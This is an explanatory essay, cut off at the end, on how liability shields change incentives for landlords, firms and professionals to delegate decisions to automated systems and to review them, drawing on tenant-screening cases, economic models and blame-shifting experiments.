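# How liability shields change incentives to delegate decisions to automated systems

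## What liability shields are and which decisions they could change

A liability shield is a legal rule that removes or limits someone's duty to pay for harm they helped to cause. US law has shields for vaccine makers, volunteers and websites that carry other people's posts, and legislators have been drafting them for AI companies since 2025. A shield may make people more willing to let an automated system make or guide a decision, and less careful about checking what it does.

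Tenant screening is a simple case. A landlord with an empty apartment can read the applications and choose a tenant, or buy reports from a screening company, which searches credit, eviction and criminal records and often summarizes them as a score or recommendation. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) reports a survey in which almost two-thirds of landlords had received reports with some AI-generated score or recommendation.

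Now suppose someone tells the landlord that using the score also protects against lawsuits. Screening companies come close to saying this. According to Upturn's *Response to the FTC's Request for Information on Tenant Screening* (2023), an advocacy group's comment to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), they market their services as the best way to comply with the relevant laws. In August 2019, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed a rule that would have made it partly true (HUD, 2019). A landlord could have defeated certain discrimination claims about an algorithmic model by showing that a "recognized third party" had created or maintained it.

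A landlord who relied on personal judgment would have had no equivalent defence. The comparison is imperfect because a tenant bringing this kind of claim has to point to a policy, and a series of one-off personal decisions may not amount to one. The marketing is also open to dispute. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB highlights accuracy problems in two reports on tenant background screening reports* (2022) recounts a warning from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer finance regulator, that scores can create legal risk for landlords, who may be unable to explain a rejection and may face discrimination claims over it. But landlords act on the protection they believe they have, which may differ from what a court would later grant.

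### The legal vocabulary

Upturn notes that some screening companies match records to applicants by name alone. If a company attaches a stranger's eviction record to an applicant with the same name, and the applicant loses the apartment as a result, whether the company pays depends on the liability rule.

| Rule | Meaning | The mistaken eviction record |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Liability only for those who took less than reasonable care | The company pays if a careful company would have compared dates of birth |
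| Strict liability | Liability for harm caused, however much care the party took | The company pays even if it compared everything it could |
| Immunity | A bar on the claim, whatever care the party took | The company pays nothing, even if it never looked past the name |
| Safe harbor | Protection only for a party that meets stated conditions | The company pays nothing if it did what the law lists, say matching on two identifiers |
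| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes proper conduct until the claimant proves otherwise | An audit certificate counts as proof of care unless the applicant can show the company was careless |
| Damage limit | A ceiling on the payment, or a ban on some kinds of it | The company pays, but never more than, say, $1,000 |

Negligence and strict liability are the ordinary starting points, and the other four rules are shields. A presumption is the weakest shield in a negligence case because the claimant normally has to prove carelessness anyway. It matters when it raises the amount of proof needed, or when the evidence is in the company's files.

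Statutes and judges use these labels loosely. US fair housing law lets landlords turn people away for convictions for making or distributing illegal drugs, and *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), a Second Circuit ruling on tenant screening, calls that provision a safe harbor. In the table's terms it is an immunity, because it sets no conditions on how carefully the landlord considers the applicant. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025), a bill also known as the RISE Act, contains a safe harbor in the strict sense. It would protect an AI developer from claims over errors that arise when a professional uses its product to serve a client, if the developer publishes technical documents about the system and describes its known failure modes. The developer would have to update them within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode, and would lose the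 protection if it acted recklessly.

The claim in the landlord's case is for disparate impact, meaning liability for a practice that harms a protected group without sufficient justification, even if no one intended the harm. It fits neither negligence nor strict liability very well. Under a 2013 HUD rule, the claimant must first prove that a practice has a discriminatory effect. The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary for a substantial and legitimate interest. If the defendant does, the claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same interest. In January 2026 HUD proposed to rescind the regulations containing this test and leave the matter to the courts (Lehman, *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, 2026).

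### Who gets the protection

A shield can cover the developer that makes an automated system, or the deployer, meaning the organisation or person that uses it to make or guide decisions. It can also cover an intermediary, such as a social network, that carries other people's content. Legislators may extend protection to others, such as researchers who test AI systems. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, records a number of requests for a safe harbor for these researchers, and some doubt about giving one to the companies that build or use the systems.

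Protecting one party from liability often leaves another with the risk. The Senate bill would protect the developer and leave the doctor or lawyer liable for the error. HUD's 2019 proposal would instead have protected the deployer. HUD reasoned that a landlord may not know what goes into a purchased model, and that a successful suit against the model's maker would fix the problem for the whole industry.

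Both arguments have some merit, because the knowledge needed to prevent harm is usually split between developers and deployers. A developer knows how it built and tested the system. As the software company Salesforce stressed in its comment to NTIA, the deployer knows the person it is dealing with and how a mistake would affect them. Putting all the liability on a party with only part of this knowledge may not lead to much extra care.

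Sometimes nobody bears the risk, even without a special statute. The Second Circuit's case concerned CrimSAFE, a CoreLogic product that searches criminal records using filters the landlord sets. In 2016 a property manager, WinnResidential, used it to turn down the disabled son of a tenant, Carmen Arroyo, over a pending shoplifting charge that she later got dismissed. The judges held that CoreLogic had not caused the denial, because WinnResidential had chosen the filters and made the decision. But in its answer to Arroyo's complaint, WinnResidential had denied knowing the facts behind such findings, because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. WinnResidential eventually settled with her, so the deployer did remain exposed to liability in this case.

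Under that ruling and HUD's proposed defence together, a tenant could lose against both the landlord and the algorithm's maker, because each could blame the other. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised this worry about the proposal, noting that courts had barely considered whether tenants could sue the maker of an algorithm. Some claims could still have survived, because HUD would have let a tenant answer the defence by showing that the landlord's own unusual use of the model caused the harm. That might have applied to WinnResidential, which had picked its own filters.

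Makers cannot always defeat claims by arguing that landlords make the final decision. CoreLogic's screening business, since renamed SafeRent, also made that argument in a separate case, but the judge refused to dismiss the claims on that ground, Fortune (2024) reports. The company settled. That case concerned the company's own score, whereas CrimSAFE filtered records to the landlord's specification, and this difference may matter. The judge in that case also ruled before any trial, while the CrimSAFE ruling followed a full trial, so it would be rash to infer a settled rule from the two.

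### Delegating and checking

Delegation means letting an automated system make a decision, or routinely following its recommendation. Checking is the effort spent testing a system before use and reviewing its outputs afterwards, including due diligence on a supplier and human oversight of individual decisions. Someone who delegates a decision can still check it, though people often treat delegating as if it meant no longer checking.

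A liability shield can change how much people delegate to automated systems without changing how much they check the results, and vice versa. Imagine a landlord who scores all 300 applications received in a year with an automated system and has someone reread 40 of the rejections. If the landlord becomes immune from liability, all 300 applications are still scored, but the rereading may stop because it takes staff time and no longer saves legal bills. A safe harbor that required the rereading could lead landlords who had avoided scores to start using them, while keeping the human review in place. A shield for the developer alone might lead the developer to test less and the deployer, who is still liable, to check more or give up the tool.

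HUD's proposal contained conditions of both kinds. One defence required the landlord to identify the model's inputs and show that none stood in for race or another protected characteristic, so somebody would have to examine the model. The third-party defence required the landlord to prove that someone else was responsible for the model, that the model was in standard use, and that the landlord used it as intended. A landlord could prove all this without learning whether the model worked.

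The number of human reviewers is a poor measure of checking because review can be nominal, meaning that it exists on paper but is too quick or too weak to catch errors. CrimSAFE's report on Arroyo's son included an instruction for staff to verify that the records applied to him. The leasing agent, whom WinnResidential had not allowed to see the full report, skipped that step and told Arroyo that the application had failed. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, can weaken review even when the reviewer has the whole file. Some firms also want their staff to think less. Upturn quotes an interview study in which landlords reportedly liked SafeRent's traffic-light ratings because "our people don't have to think".

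There can be decent reasons for this. WinnResidential hid the full reports from on-site staff because it feared that leasing commissions would sway them. HUD argued that algorithmic models can extend credit to communities that lenders have underserved. A business association told NTIA that insurers had been able to analyse images of car crashes with AI for years, but had been afraid to do so because of the potential liability. If such a tool is more accurate than the people it would assist, fear of lawsuits is keeping a less accurate process in place, and a shield that increased delegation would do some good.

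Upturn replies that, in housing, taking away a landlord's discretion does not remove bias, because the credit, eviction and criminal records behind the scores already reflect discrimination. Both points can be true, so whether more delegation is good depends on how the system's errors compare with those of the people it replaces, and on whether anyone is in a position to notice them. Less checking is harder to defend, although some checks cost more than the errors they catch.

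### What else keeps people careful

A liability shield changes behaviour only if the threat of paying damages was already influencing decisions, and often that threat had little effect. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told NTIA that people harmed by an automated decision may not know that a system was involved, let alone how it works. Immunity is worth little to a company that no one was going to sue, unless the company overestimates the risk of a lawsuit.

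Even after a shield blocks private lawsuits, people may keep checking automated decisions because of other pressures, most obviously from regulators. The FTC has in some cases required companies to destroy algorithms they built with unlawfully obtained data, and the CFPB has insisted that lenders explain credit denials even when an algorithm was involved. A law that blocks private claims may leave such powers intact, depending on its wording.

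Reputation works best when the people harmed by errors are also the customers, because they can leave and warn others. In tenant screening, the customer is the landlord. An applicant harmed by a false record didn't choose the screening company and can't switch to another.

Insurance can substitute for a careful court, since an insurer that expects to pay claims can charge careless clients more or demand tests before it covers them. But the insurer cares because of the claims. If a shield abolishes them, the insurer loses its reason to ask questions, so liability insurance is likely to weaken along with liability itself. (It can also dull caution where liability is intact, by paying bills that a careless client would otherwise feel.)

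Contracts can also affect how much reason a supplier has to take care. A landlord could require a screening company to cover the cost of any lawsuit its errors cause, which would give the company a reason to check its records even if tenants could not sue it. In practice, the supplier often writes the terms. RealPage, a large screening company, disclaims liability for the accuracy of its information, according to Upturn, and this works as a private shield against its own customers. Another Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would stop AI developers from using contracts with deployers to limit their liability unreasonably, according to *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Leake & Andersson.

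These substitutes can fail in the same way as human review. The Future Society, a policy group, warned NTIA of "liability-washing", in which a company commissions an outside audit to escape liability. If an insurer or legislature requires only a certificate, companies can meet the requirement without making their systems safer.

### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence can establish how much a shield changes either choice. Economic theory can show the direction of an incentive under stated assumptions, such as who can foresee an error and who pays for it, but not the size of its effect. Researchers can measure that size in experiments, and by randomly assigning people to face blame or escape it, they can tell whether the difference in exposure caused the difference in behaviour. But participants usually play for small sums and don't risk being sued.

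Field studies follow professionals with real careers at stake, often before and after a change in the law. But other things change at the same time, and many of these studies concern human decisions made without an automated system. Histories of particular areas of law cover real shields alongside real automated systems, but usually lack a comparable group without the shield. They are therefore better evidence of how a rule works in practice than of what it caused.

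Four areas are especially useful for studying how liability shields affect delegation to automated systems. Online platforms in the United States have broad immunity for what their users post, and they rely heavily on software to moderate it. In credit reporting, the law limits when people can sue over errors in their files, and a largely automated system handles their disputes. In housing, HUD tried to write a defence specifically for landlords who use algorithms. In driver assistance, a car steers and brakes while a person is supposed to supervise, which raises the question of who is responsible for a crash when the person was not watching.

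## What economic theory predicts

In the economic theory of accident law, people who must pay for the harm they cause will spend money on prevention as long as it costs less than the harm it avoids. They will also consider whether the activity is worth its risks. If somebody else bears the harm, they have less reason to do either.

### Care and activity

The usual formula for care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, in which Judge Learned Hand (1947) had to decide whether a barge's owner had been careless in leaving it unattended. In January 1944 the barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose from a Manhattan pier, drifted onto a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the attendant had left the previous afternoon and nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

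Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge breaks away (P), the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand did not assign numbers to these. He cited the short January days and the wartime traffic in the harbor, and held that someone should have been aboard during working hours. He left the owner to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

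Under strict liability an owner would make the same calculation without a court, because skipping a precaution that costs less than PL loses the owner money. Both rules should therefore produce the same care, at least if courts calculate correctly, but they differ in how much of the activity people do. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the two rules assuming that people are risk-neutral and that the legal system costs nothing to run. A negligence rule gives careful people no reason to do less of a dangerous activity. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* uses the example of driving. A court will ask whether a driver was speeding but not whether the trip was worth making, so people who drive carefully still drive too much.

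For automated decisions, the level of activity is the number of decisions a firm makes. The difference between the two rules may matter more here than for barges, because running software one more time costs almost nothing.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm decides on applications, and a wrong decision costs the applicant $1,000. The firm can use a human, a machine alone, or a machine whose outputs a competent person reviews. It can also pay for nominal review, which in this example catches no errors. The numbers are invented.

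| Method | Firm's own cost per decision | Error rate | Expected harm to applicants | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | $20 | 4% | $40 | $60 |
| Machine alone | $1 | 6% | $60 | $61 |
| Machine with real review | $9 | 2% | $20 | $29 |
| Machine with nominal review | $3 | 6% | $60 | $63 |

Real review adds $8 to the cost of the machine and prevents $40 of expected harm, so it easily passes Hand's test. The reviewed machine is also the best of the four methods for the firm and applicants together. The firm's choice depends on how much of the harm it has to pay for. The next table gives the firm's cost per decision under four rules, assuming it is always liable for human decisions.

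| Method | Full liability | Shield for all machine decisions | Shield only with real review | Shield with any review, even nominal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | $60 | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Machine alone | $61 | $1 | $61 | $61 |
| Machine with real review | $29 | $9 | $9 | $9 |
| Machine with nominal review | $63 | $3 | $63 | $3 |
| **Firm's choice** | Real review | Machine alone | Real review | Nominal review |
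| **Total cost of that choice** | $29 | $61 | $29 | $63 |

Under full liability, the firm chooses the machine with human review. A shield covering all machine decisions lets it save $8 by dropping the review, and applicants lose another $40. The firm delegates to the machine with or without the shield, so the shield changes only whether it reviews the decisions. If meaningful review were impossible, for example because nobody could interpret the machine's outputs, the same shield would instead change whether the firm delegates. A liable firm would choose the human, who would cost it $60 compared with $61 for the machine, while a shielded firm would choose the machine.

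Making the shield conditional on real review leads the firm to review decisions again. This resembles a negligence rule, except that the legislature rather than a judge decides what counts as careful. As under negligence, a firm that takes the required care can ignore the remaining harm when choosing how many decisions to make. The reviewed machine still does $20 of harm per decision, which the firm no longer pays for. If a decision is worth $15 to the firm, it will go ahead at a private cost of $9, even though the total cost is $29. A fully liable firm would not have made that decision.

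The last column has the worst result. Nominal review prevents no harm, so no firm would pay for it under ordinary strict liability. Firms buy it here only because it qualifies them for the shield, and the total cost is $2 higher than if the legislature had granted the shield without requiring review. The outcome depends on whether courts can distinguish the two kinds of review, a practical question that the arithmetic cannot settle.

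So far, every applicant who suffers a wrong decision has sued and won, but in practice many will not. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, counts the chance of escaping a lawsuit among four considerations that bear on the choice between liability and regulation. Let p be the share of victims who sue successfully. Without a shield, the machine alone costs the firm 1 + 60p and the reviewed machine costs 9 + 20p. Review is worth paying for if

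1 + 60p > 9 + 20p

which means that p must be above 20%. With a safe harbor for real review, the reviewed machine costs a flat $9, and the condition becomes

1 + 60p > 9

so p must be above 13.3%. If between 13.3% and 20% of victims sue, the safe harbor produces review that ordinary liability would not. If fewer do, the firm ignores the safe harbor and runs the machine unreviewed. A safe harbor that accepts nominal review attracts firms as soon as p passes 3.3%, so it would probably be popular, but the firms that joined would be no more careful than before.

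A limit on damages has much the same effect as a low probability *p* that a victim sues. If every victim sues but damages are limited to $200 per error, the firm is indifferent between reviewing and not reviewing. If the limit is any lower, the firm stops reviewing.

### When a shield does no damage, or some good

Review is worthwhile in the example above, but it would not be if the machine alone erred 1% of the time and review only halved that rate, at the same prices. The total cost would then be $11 without review and $14 with it. Skipping review would be the better choice, and a firm would skip it whether it was fully liable or shielded for all machine decisions. The shield would shift the remaining harm from the firm to the applicants, which may be unfair, but it would not change which method the firm chooses.

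A safe harbor conditional on review distorts the firm's choice. The machine alone costs the firm $11 per decision, while the reviewed machine, with liability protection, costs it $9. The firm therefore pays for a review that isn't worth having, and society loses $3 on every decision. Sarel raises a similar concern in *Restraining ChatGPT* (2023) about the European Union's proposals for AI, which tied liability to regulatory duties. Defendants might comply more than is useful in order to stay out of court. As machines become more reliable, a review requirement written today will more often lead firms to pay for unnecessary reviews.

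A shield can also reduce harm. Suppose the error rates are the original ones, but people can sue over the machine's mistakes and not over a human's. This could happen in housing, where one-off personal decisions may be harder to challenge than a policy. The human now costs the firm $20 and the reviewed machine costs it $29, so the firm keeps the human, and the total cost is $60. A shield conditional on real review would cut the firm's cost for the reviewed machine to $9, so the firm would switch to it and the total would fall to $29. A shield for all machine decisions would lead the firm to use the unreviewed machine instead, and the total would rise slightly, from $60 to $61.

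The argument for using liability shields to encourage delegation depends on two premises. The first is that the machine, as the firm would actually use it, makes fewer or less costly errors than the human it replaces. The second is that the law imposes heavier liability for the machine's errors than for the human's. If the second premise is false, a firm that pays for both kinds of error already has an incentive to switch.

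There is some evidence that algorithms can improve decisions in particular fields. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) cites a 2018 analysis of bail decisions by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or reduce the jail population by 42% without increasing crime. Deterring courts from using algorithms would mean losing gains that large. But the estimate is of what the algorithm could achieve, and a judge who follows it selectively, or a county that buys a worse one, may not get the same result.

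### Developer or deployer

In the worked example, a single firm ran the machine and was liable for its errors, but the developer and the deployer are usually separate parties. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models this separation with an expert, such as a surgeon, who must choose between a safe treatment and a risky operation.

The operation benefits the surgeon, but in bad cases it harms the patient by more than that benefit and also damages the surgeon's reputation. Before deciding whether to operate, the surgeon can buy advice from an AI system. The system either works properly and gives correct advice, or hallucinates and gives advice no better than a coin toss. The surgeon can pay for a check that catches some hallucinations. The developer can spend money to make hallucinations rarer, but the surgeon can't see how much it has spent. In this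 model, operator liability means liability for the surgeon, which is what remains if a law shields the developer.

In one illustration, an operation is worth 4 to the surgeon, in arbitrary units. It goes wrong 30% of the time, in which case the patient loses 20 and the surgeon loses 4 in reputation. Checking the advice costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. Without advice, a liable surgeon would not operate, because the expected loss of 7.2 (30% of 24) exceeds the gain of 4.

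With these numbers, the paper's formulas imply that a liable surgeon would not use a system that works properly less than 14% of the time. Between 14% and 89%, the surgeon would use it but check any advice to operate, and above 89% would follow its advice without checking. For a system of given quality, these choices are also best for society, because the surgeon bears every cost they create. This is the paper's main argument for operator liability, under which people stop checking once checking costs more than it saves.

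If the developer is liable whenever the surgeon follows its system's advice, the surgeon still has a 30% chance of losing 4 in reputation, which is an expected loss of 1.2 against a gain of 4. The surgeon therefore operates whenever the system recommends it and never checks the recommendation, however bad the system is. Even a system that gives useless advice is worth buying, because the developer pays the damages when the surgeon follows it.

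When the developer is liable, surgeons who care more about their reputation behave less badly and may keep checking the system's output. They may even check in cases where a liable surgeon would not, because they are willing to try systems that a liable surgeon would reject.

De Chiara and colleagues also claim that developer liability can discourage surgeons from using a system of middling quality, because surgeons know they won't check it and want to protect their reputations. It is hard to see how this could happen if the system and its price stay the same. A surgeon who would buy the system, check it and act on the result when liable could do the same when the developer is liable, and would be no worse off. The condition in the paper's proof also cannot be met, because within the range of cases it specifies, a check would have to catch more than 100% of hallucinations.

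The paper describes a different way that developer liability can still reduce adoption. If surgeons never check the system and the developer must pay for their mistakes, it may have to charge more than the system is worth to the surgeons, so nobody buys it. In the illustration, this keeps the system off the market until the existing technology works properly about 23% of the time. If surgeons were liable, they would use the system, with checks, once that figure reached 14%.

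The argument for holding developers liable is that it gives them a reason to invest in accuracy. If only surgeons are liable, the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because surgeons cannot see the improvement and won't pay extra for it. A liable developer invests, but less if it expects surgeons to check the output. If checks catch 80% of hallucinations, preventing one saves the developer only a fifth as much in expected damages as it would without checks.

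Which effect is larger depends on how well the technology already works. With the illustrative numbers, operator liability gives the better overall result until the existing technology works properly about 65% of the time, after which developer liability does better. At 65%, a liable surgeon would still check, but the developer's investment is worth more than the checks. A shield for developers might therefore make sense while a technology is immature and stop making sense as it improves.

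This trade-off disappears if surgeons can observe the system's accuracy. They will then pay more for a better system, and operator liability alone gives both parties the right incentives. A developer's shield should therefore do less damage if the developer must publish trustworthy information about errors. The Senate bill described earlier has a condition of this kind, but it requires a list of known failure modes, which is less informative than a measured accuracy rate.

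The paper also considers a conditional rule, under which the surgeon is liable unless they check the advice, in which case the developer is liable. Surgeons then check more than under either of the other rules, and more than is worthwhile. In the illustration, if a court can verify that surgeons checked but not what they found, they stop checking only when the system works properly about 95% of the time. But a surgeon who discovers that the advice was a hallucination operates anyway, because the check has already moved the liability to the developer and the threat to the surgeon's reputation is too small to stop them. To prevent this, a court would need a record of what the check found.

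For low-risk decisions, where the surgeon would follow favorable advice anyway, checking the advice for hallucinations may serve only to shift the blame. If a court can see the result, the check shifts blame only when it finds nothing wrong, so the surgeon has more reason to pay for a check that is worse at catching hallucinations. Even a fairly strict condition for the liability shield can therefore create demand for weak review.

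In the model, leaving neither party liable combines the bad results of both rules. The developer has no reason to invest, and only reputation limits the risks the surgeon takes. Overlapping shields, such as those a rejected tenant might face, could have the same effect.

These results assume one developer and one expert, who can both pay damages in full and cannot reallocate them by contract. The thresholds also depend heavily on how much a mistake would hurt the expert's reputation, which varies a great deal. A surgeon whose patient dies may lose referrals, whereas a landlord who wrongly rejects an applicant will probably never hear about it. The landlord's case is closer to the illustration, in which the expert stops checking altogether when the developer is liable.

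### Users who trust the machine too much

The experts in that model know roughly how good the system is, or at least guess correctly on average. Real users may not, and liability affects their decisions only through the error rate they believe the system has. In the worked example, the machine errs 6% of the time, and real review catches two-thirds of those errors. A fully liable firm would still skip the review if it believed the error rate was below 1.2%. The firm would pay for its mistake later, after applicants had already been harmed.

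Obidzinski and Oytana's 2025 paper examines how this affects the best division of liability. A developer chooses how accurate to make a prediction, such as whether a patient has a disease, and sells it to a user. The user then decides how much effort to spend on a separate question that the system cannot answer, such as whether this patient would benefit from treatment. If the prediction supports acting and the user finds no reason not to, they act, and a wrong prediction then harms someone.

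The user's return on additional effort is

α × (1 − q̃) × (1 − v) × c

where α is the share of the damages that the user must pay, q̃ is the accuracy the user believes the system has, v is the chance that going ahead would pay off if the prediction were right, and c is the harm. With an accurate belief and full liability (α = 1), this equals the benefit to society, and the user makes the right effort. The developer also chooses the right accuracy, because the user recognises it and pays for it. Full user liability is therefore the best rule in this case. De Chiara and colleagues reach a different conclusion about investment mainly because they assume that users can't see the accuracy they are paying for.

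Users who overestimate a system's accuracy put too little effort into guarding against its errors, even when they are fully liable. If a system is wrong 10% of the time and the user thinks it is wrong 5% of the time, the perceived benefit of that effort is half the actual benefit. The developer also invests too much in accuracy if users overestimate how much an improvement helps them, and too little if they underestimate it.

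Obidzinski and Oytana show that making the developer bear some of the damages can help, but not that it always does. Moving liability to the developer reduces the user's share, α, which directly makes the user even less careful. It may also indirectly make the user more careful, if the developer responds by making the system less accurate and so gives the user more reason to think. The change helps only if this indirect effect outweighs the direct one or if accuracy was excessive to begin with. A shield is therefore risky when the user overrates the system, because it weakens a motive for care that was already too weak.

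How much this matters depends on how common overconfidence is, and the studies the paper reviews disagree. One found that managers rely too much on AI advice, another that radiologists use it too little, and a third found no strong tendency either way among child protection workers. The model predicts the opposite problem for people who underrate the machine, who spend too much effort second-guessing it when they are fully liable. The model also assumes a fixed rule for when the user goes ahead, so it leaves out the errors a user could make by overriding an unfavorable prediction or ignoring the system altogether.

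### Attention and autonomy

Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, study systems that act on their own and call on a person only when they can't handle a situation, as driver-assistance systems like Tesla's do. The more the system can handle, the less often the user must step in and the less closely they watch in the meantime, so the interventions that are still needed go wrong more badly.

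The paper starts with a numerical example in which the user loses 40 in effort from each intervention, on top of any harm. The profits below are those the developer earns at a price the paper treats as acceptable to everyone.

| Autonomy | Chance that the user must step in | Expected harm if they do | Development cost | Cost to society | Developer's profit if users are liable | Developer's profit if it is liable |
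|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 60% | 20 | 5 | 41 | 11 | −1 |
| High | 20% | 30 | 25 | 39 | 7 | 1 |

High autonomy is best for society, at 39, because the user rarely has to intervene, and this outweighs the poor quality of the interventions. If users are liable, however, the developer earns more from the low-autonomy system. If the developer is liable, it earns more from the high-autonomy system, because it now pays for the harm and high autonomy reduces expected harm from 12 to 6.

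However, the developer may then sell to fewer people. In the example, a quarter of users are naive, meaning they don't realise their attention will lapse. They value the system only for the effort it saves and will pay 32 for the high-autonomy version. The other users also value having the developer pay for any harm, so they will pay 42. If the developer charges 42, it loses the naive users but raises its profit from 1 to 2. The naive users then do everything themselves, which is the most expensive arrangement for society.

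Users who are liable and foresee the harm would pay only 14 for the low-autonomy system, not the 16 used in the paper, so the developer's profit is 9 rather than 11. The developer still prefers low autonomy. More importantly, the paper omits the case in which a liable developer sells the low-autonomy system only to the more realistic users. They would pay 26 for it, and the developer would earn 5.5, more than from any other option. With these numbers, developer liability leads to a less autonomous system and fewer people using it. The cost to society is 44.5, compared with 41 when users are liable.

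In this example, a liability shield for the developer would do some good. In the general model, the case for a shield is more mixed, because developer liability increases investment in autonomy as long as the developer keeps selling to everyone. Policymakers have to weigh that increase against slower adoption.

In an extension that bears more directly on checking, users choose how attentive to be. It assumes that attention takes effort and that all users know their own limits. Users' attention rises with their share of the liability. The best rule is to make the user fully liable and the developer not at all, because the price users are willing to pay already makes the developer take the harm into account. Liability has less effect on attention when the system is more autonomous. Someone who expects to step in only once a year may not stay alert, even if a lapse could lead to a large bill.

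The model assumes that the system outperforms the user and that harm occurs only when the user intervenes, and both assumptions favor delegation. It therefore does not cover a machine that makes a mistake on its own while the person who should have noticed is looking elsewhere. De Chiara and colleagues' surgeon example fits that situation better, although surgeons choose when to check, while drivers often have no warning that they need to.

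### Users who cannot pay

Being unable to pay damages already acts as a kind of liability shield. If the firm in the worked example could pay only $150 of each $1,000 award, it would drop real review just as it would under a $150 damage limit. The obvious remedy is to collect the rest from the machine's manufacturer, and *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) examines when that works. Its main example is guns, but the reasoning applies to any product whose users can injure other people.

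In one basic model, manufacturers compete, buyers can see how safe a product is, and both sides can take precautions. If users can pay for all the harm they cause, they alone should be liable. They will then be careful, demand safe products and buy the right number of them. If they can't pay for all of it, they will be careless and choose cheap, dangerous products. The best form of strict liability then makes users pay as much as they can and manufacturers pay the rest. Users are still not careful enough, but the product is as safe as it should be, given how people will use it, and its price reflects the harm it does.

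Making manufacturers liable when users can't pay damages can fail badly if some users are much more dangerous than others. Hay and Spier give the example of a product that costs $10 to make. Of its potential buyers, 99% are harmless and value it at $12.99. The other 1% each cause $300 of harm and value it at $310.01. None of them can pay damages. If the manufacturer isn't liable, the price is $10 and everyone buys. This is the right outcome, since even the dangerous users value the product at one cent more than its production cost plus the harm they cause. If the manufacturer is liable, it must add the average harm of $3 to the price. At $13, the harmless users stop buying. Only dangerous users remain, so the price rises to $310 and nearly all the product's benefit is lost.

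The numbers are deliberately extreme, and the result reverses if the dangerous users are the ones who leave when the price rises. Still, the result shows that if AI developers must pay for harm caused by poorer deployers, careful deployers may end up paying for careless ones. A shield for the developer would avoid this, but victims of the careless deployers would then recover nothing, and neither the developer nor those deployers would have enough reason to prevent the harm.

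The problem arises because the manufacturer cannot tell its customers apart and usually has no control over the product after selling it. A developer that runs its system on its own servers may have more information and control. It could see, for instance, that a deployer accepts every recommendation within two seconds, and charge that deployer more or cut off its access. Making the developer liable for the deployer's mistakes gives it a reason to monitor how the deployer uses the system.

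## Experiments on delegating to escape blame

Economic models predict that people take less care when somebody else pays for the harm. Experimenters have tested a related idea, that people delegate decisions to avoid blame. Blame differs from liability, but juries decide many liability cases, and someone who expects to escape criticism may also expect to escape a lawsuit.

The research began with human delegates. In a 2012 experiment by the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher, some participants preferred to let another person make a moral decision for them. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, group it with other experiments showing that people behave more selfishly when they can delegate and that third parties punish them less for it. The delegate may not need any power over the outcome. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, cite an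 experiment in which people shifted blame onto a delegate who had none. This suggests that people might also be able to shift blame onto a machine.

### Who gets the blame when a machine fails

Feier and colleagues tested this with 149 people at a German university. Participants had five minutes to solve ten visual puzzles. They then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would decide another participant's bonus. For about half of them the delegate was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the decider's pay by up to €4, and named an amount for each possible case before learning what had happened.

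| Average change in the decider's pay | Own work failed | Delegate failed | Own work succeeded | Delegate succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate was a person | +€0.73 | +€0.83 | +€2.03 | +€2.09 |
| Delegate was a machine | +€0.85 | +€1.30 | +€2.38 | +€2.70 |

Even failure earned a small reward on average, so "less punishment" here means a larger reward. Deciders got 44 cents more when a machine failed than when they failed themselves, a statistically significant difference. When a human delegate failed, the difference was 10 cents and could easily have been due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines make it easier to avoid punishment.

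The evidence for this is fairly weak. Hüholt and Szech compared each kind of delegate with the decider's own work, but never directly compared the machine with the person. By a rough calculation from their reported p-values, a gap this large between the two groups would turn up about one time in five even if the kind of delegate made no difference. Participants also paid 32 cents more when a machine succeeded than when the decider did, so they may simply have approved of using the machine, though that difference was not significant. But in an earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in 2018, as Hüholt and Szech recount, observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than for delegating to a person.

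The deciders didn't clearly take advantage of any leniency. In the machine group, 56% delegated, compared with 46% in the other group, and the difference was not significant. But with about 75 people in each group, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 points lower to 26 points higher in the machine group, so the experiment can't rule out a large effect. The best predictor of delegating was how many puzzles people thought they had got wrong, which is a good reason to let someone else's answers count. The deciders may also not have expected others to go easier on them, in which case leniency wouldn't have affected their choice.

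### Why people hand moral choices to AI

Hüholt and Szech found a clearer preference for machines in an experiment where 5,639 participants faced a real choice between two charities. By default, $5 would go to a mosquito net for one child. Participants could instead send $7 to another charity for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The experimenters paid out one donation in ten. Half the participants could pass the decision to another participant, and the other half could pass it to an AI system they learned nothing about. Anyone who delegated would never find out which charity got the money.

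In the first experiment, with 800 people who were mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to a person. In the second, with about 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to a person. Making the choice more unpleasant, by asking which of two donation vouchers to destroy, had no significant effect.

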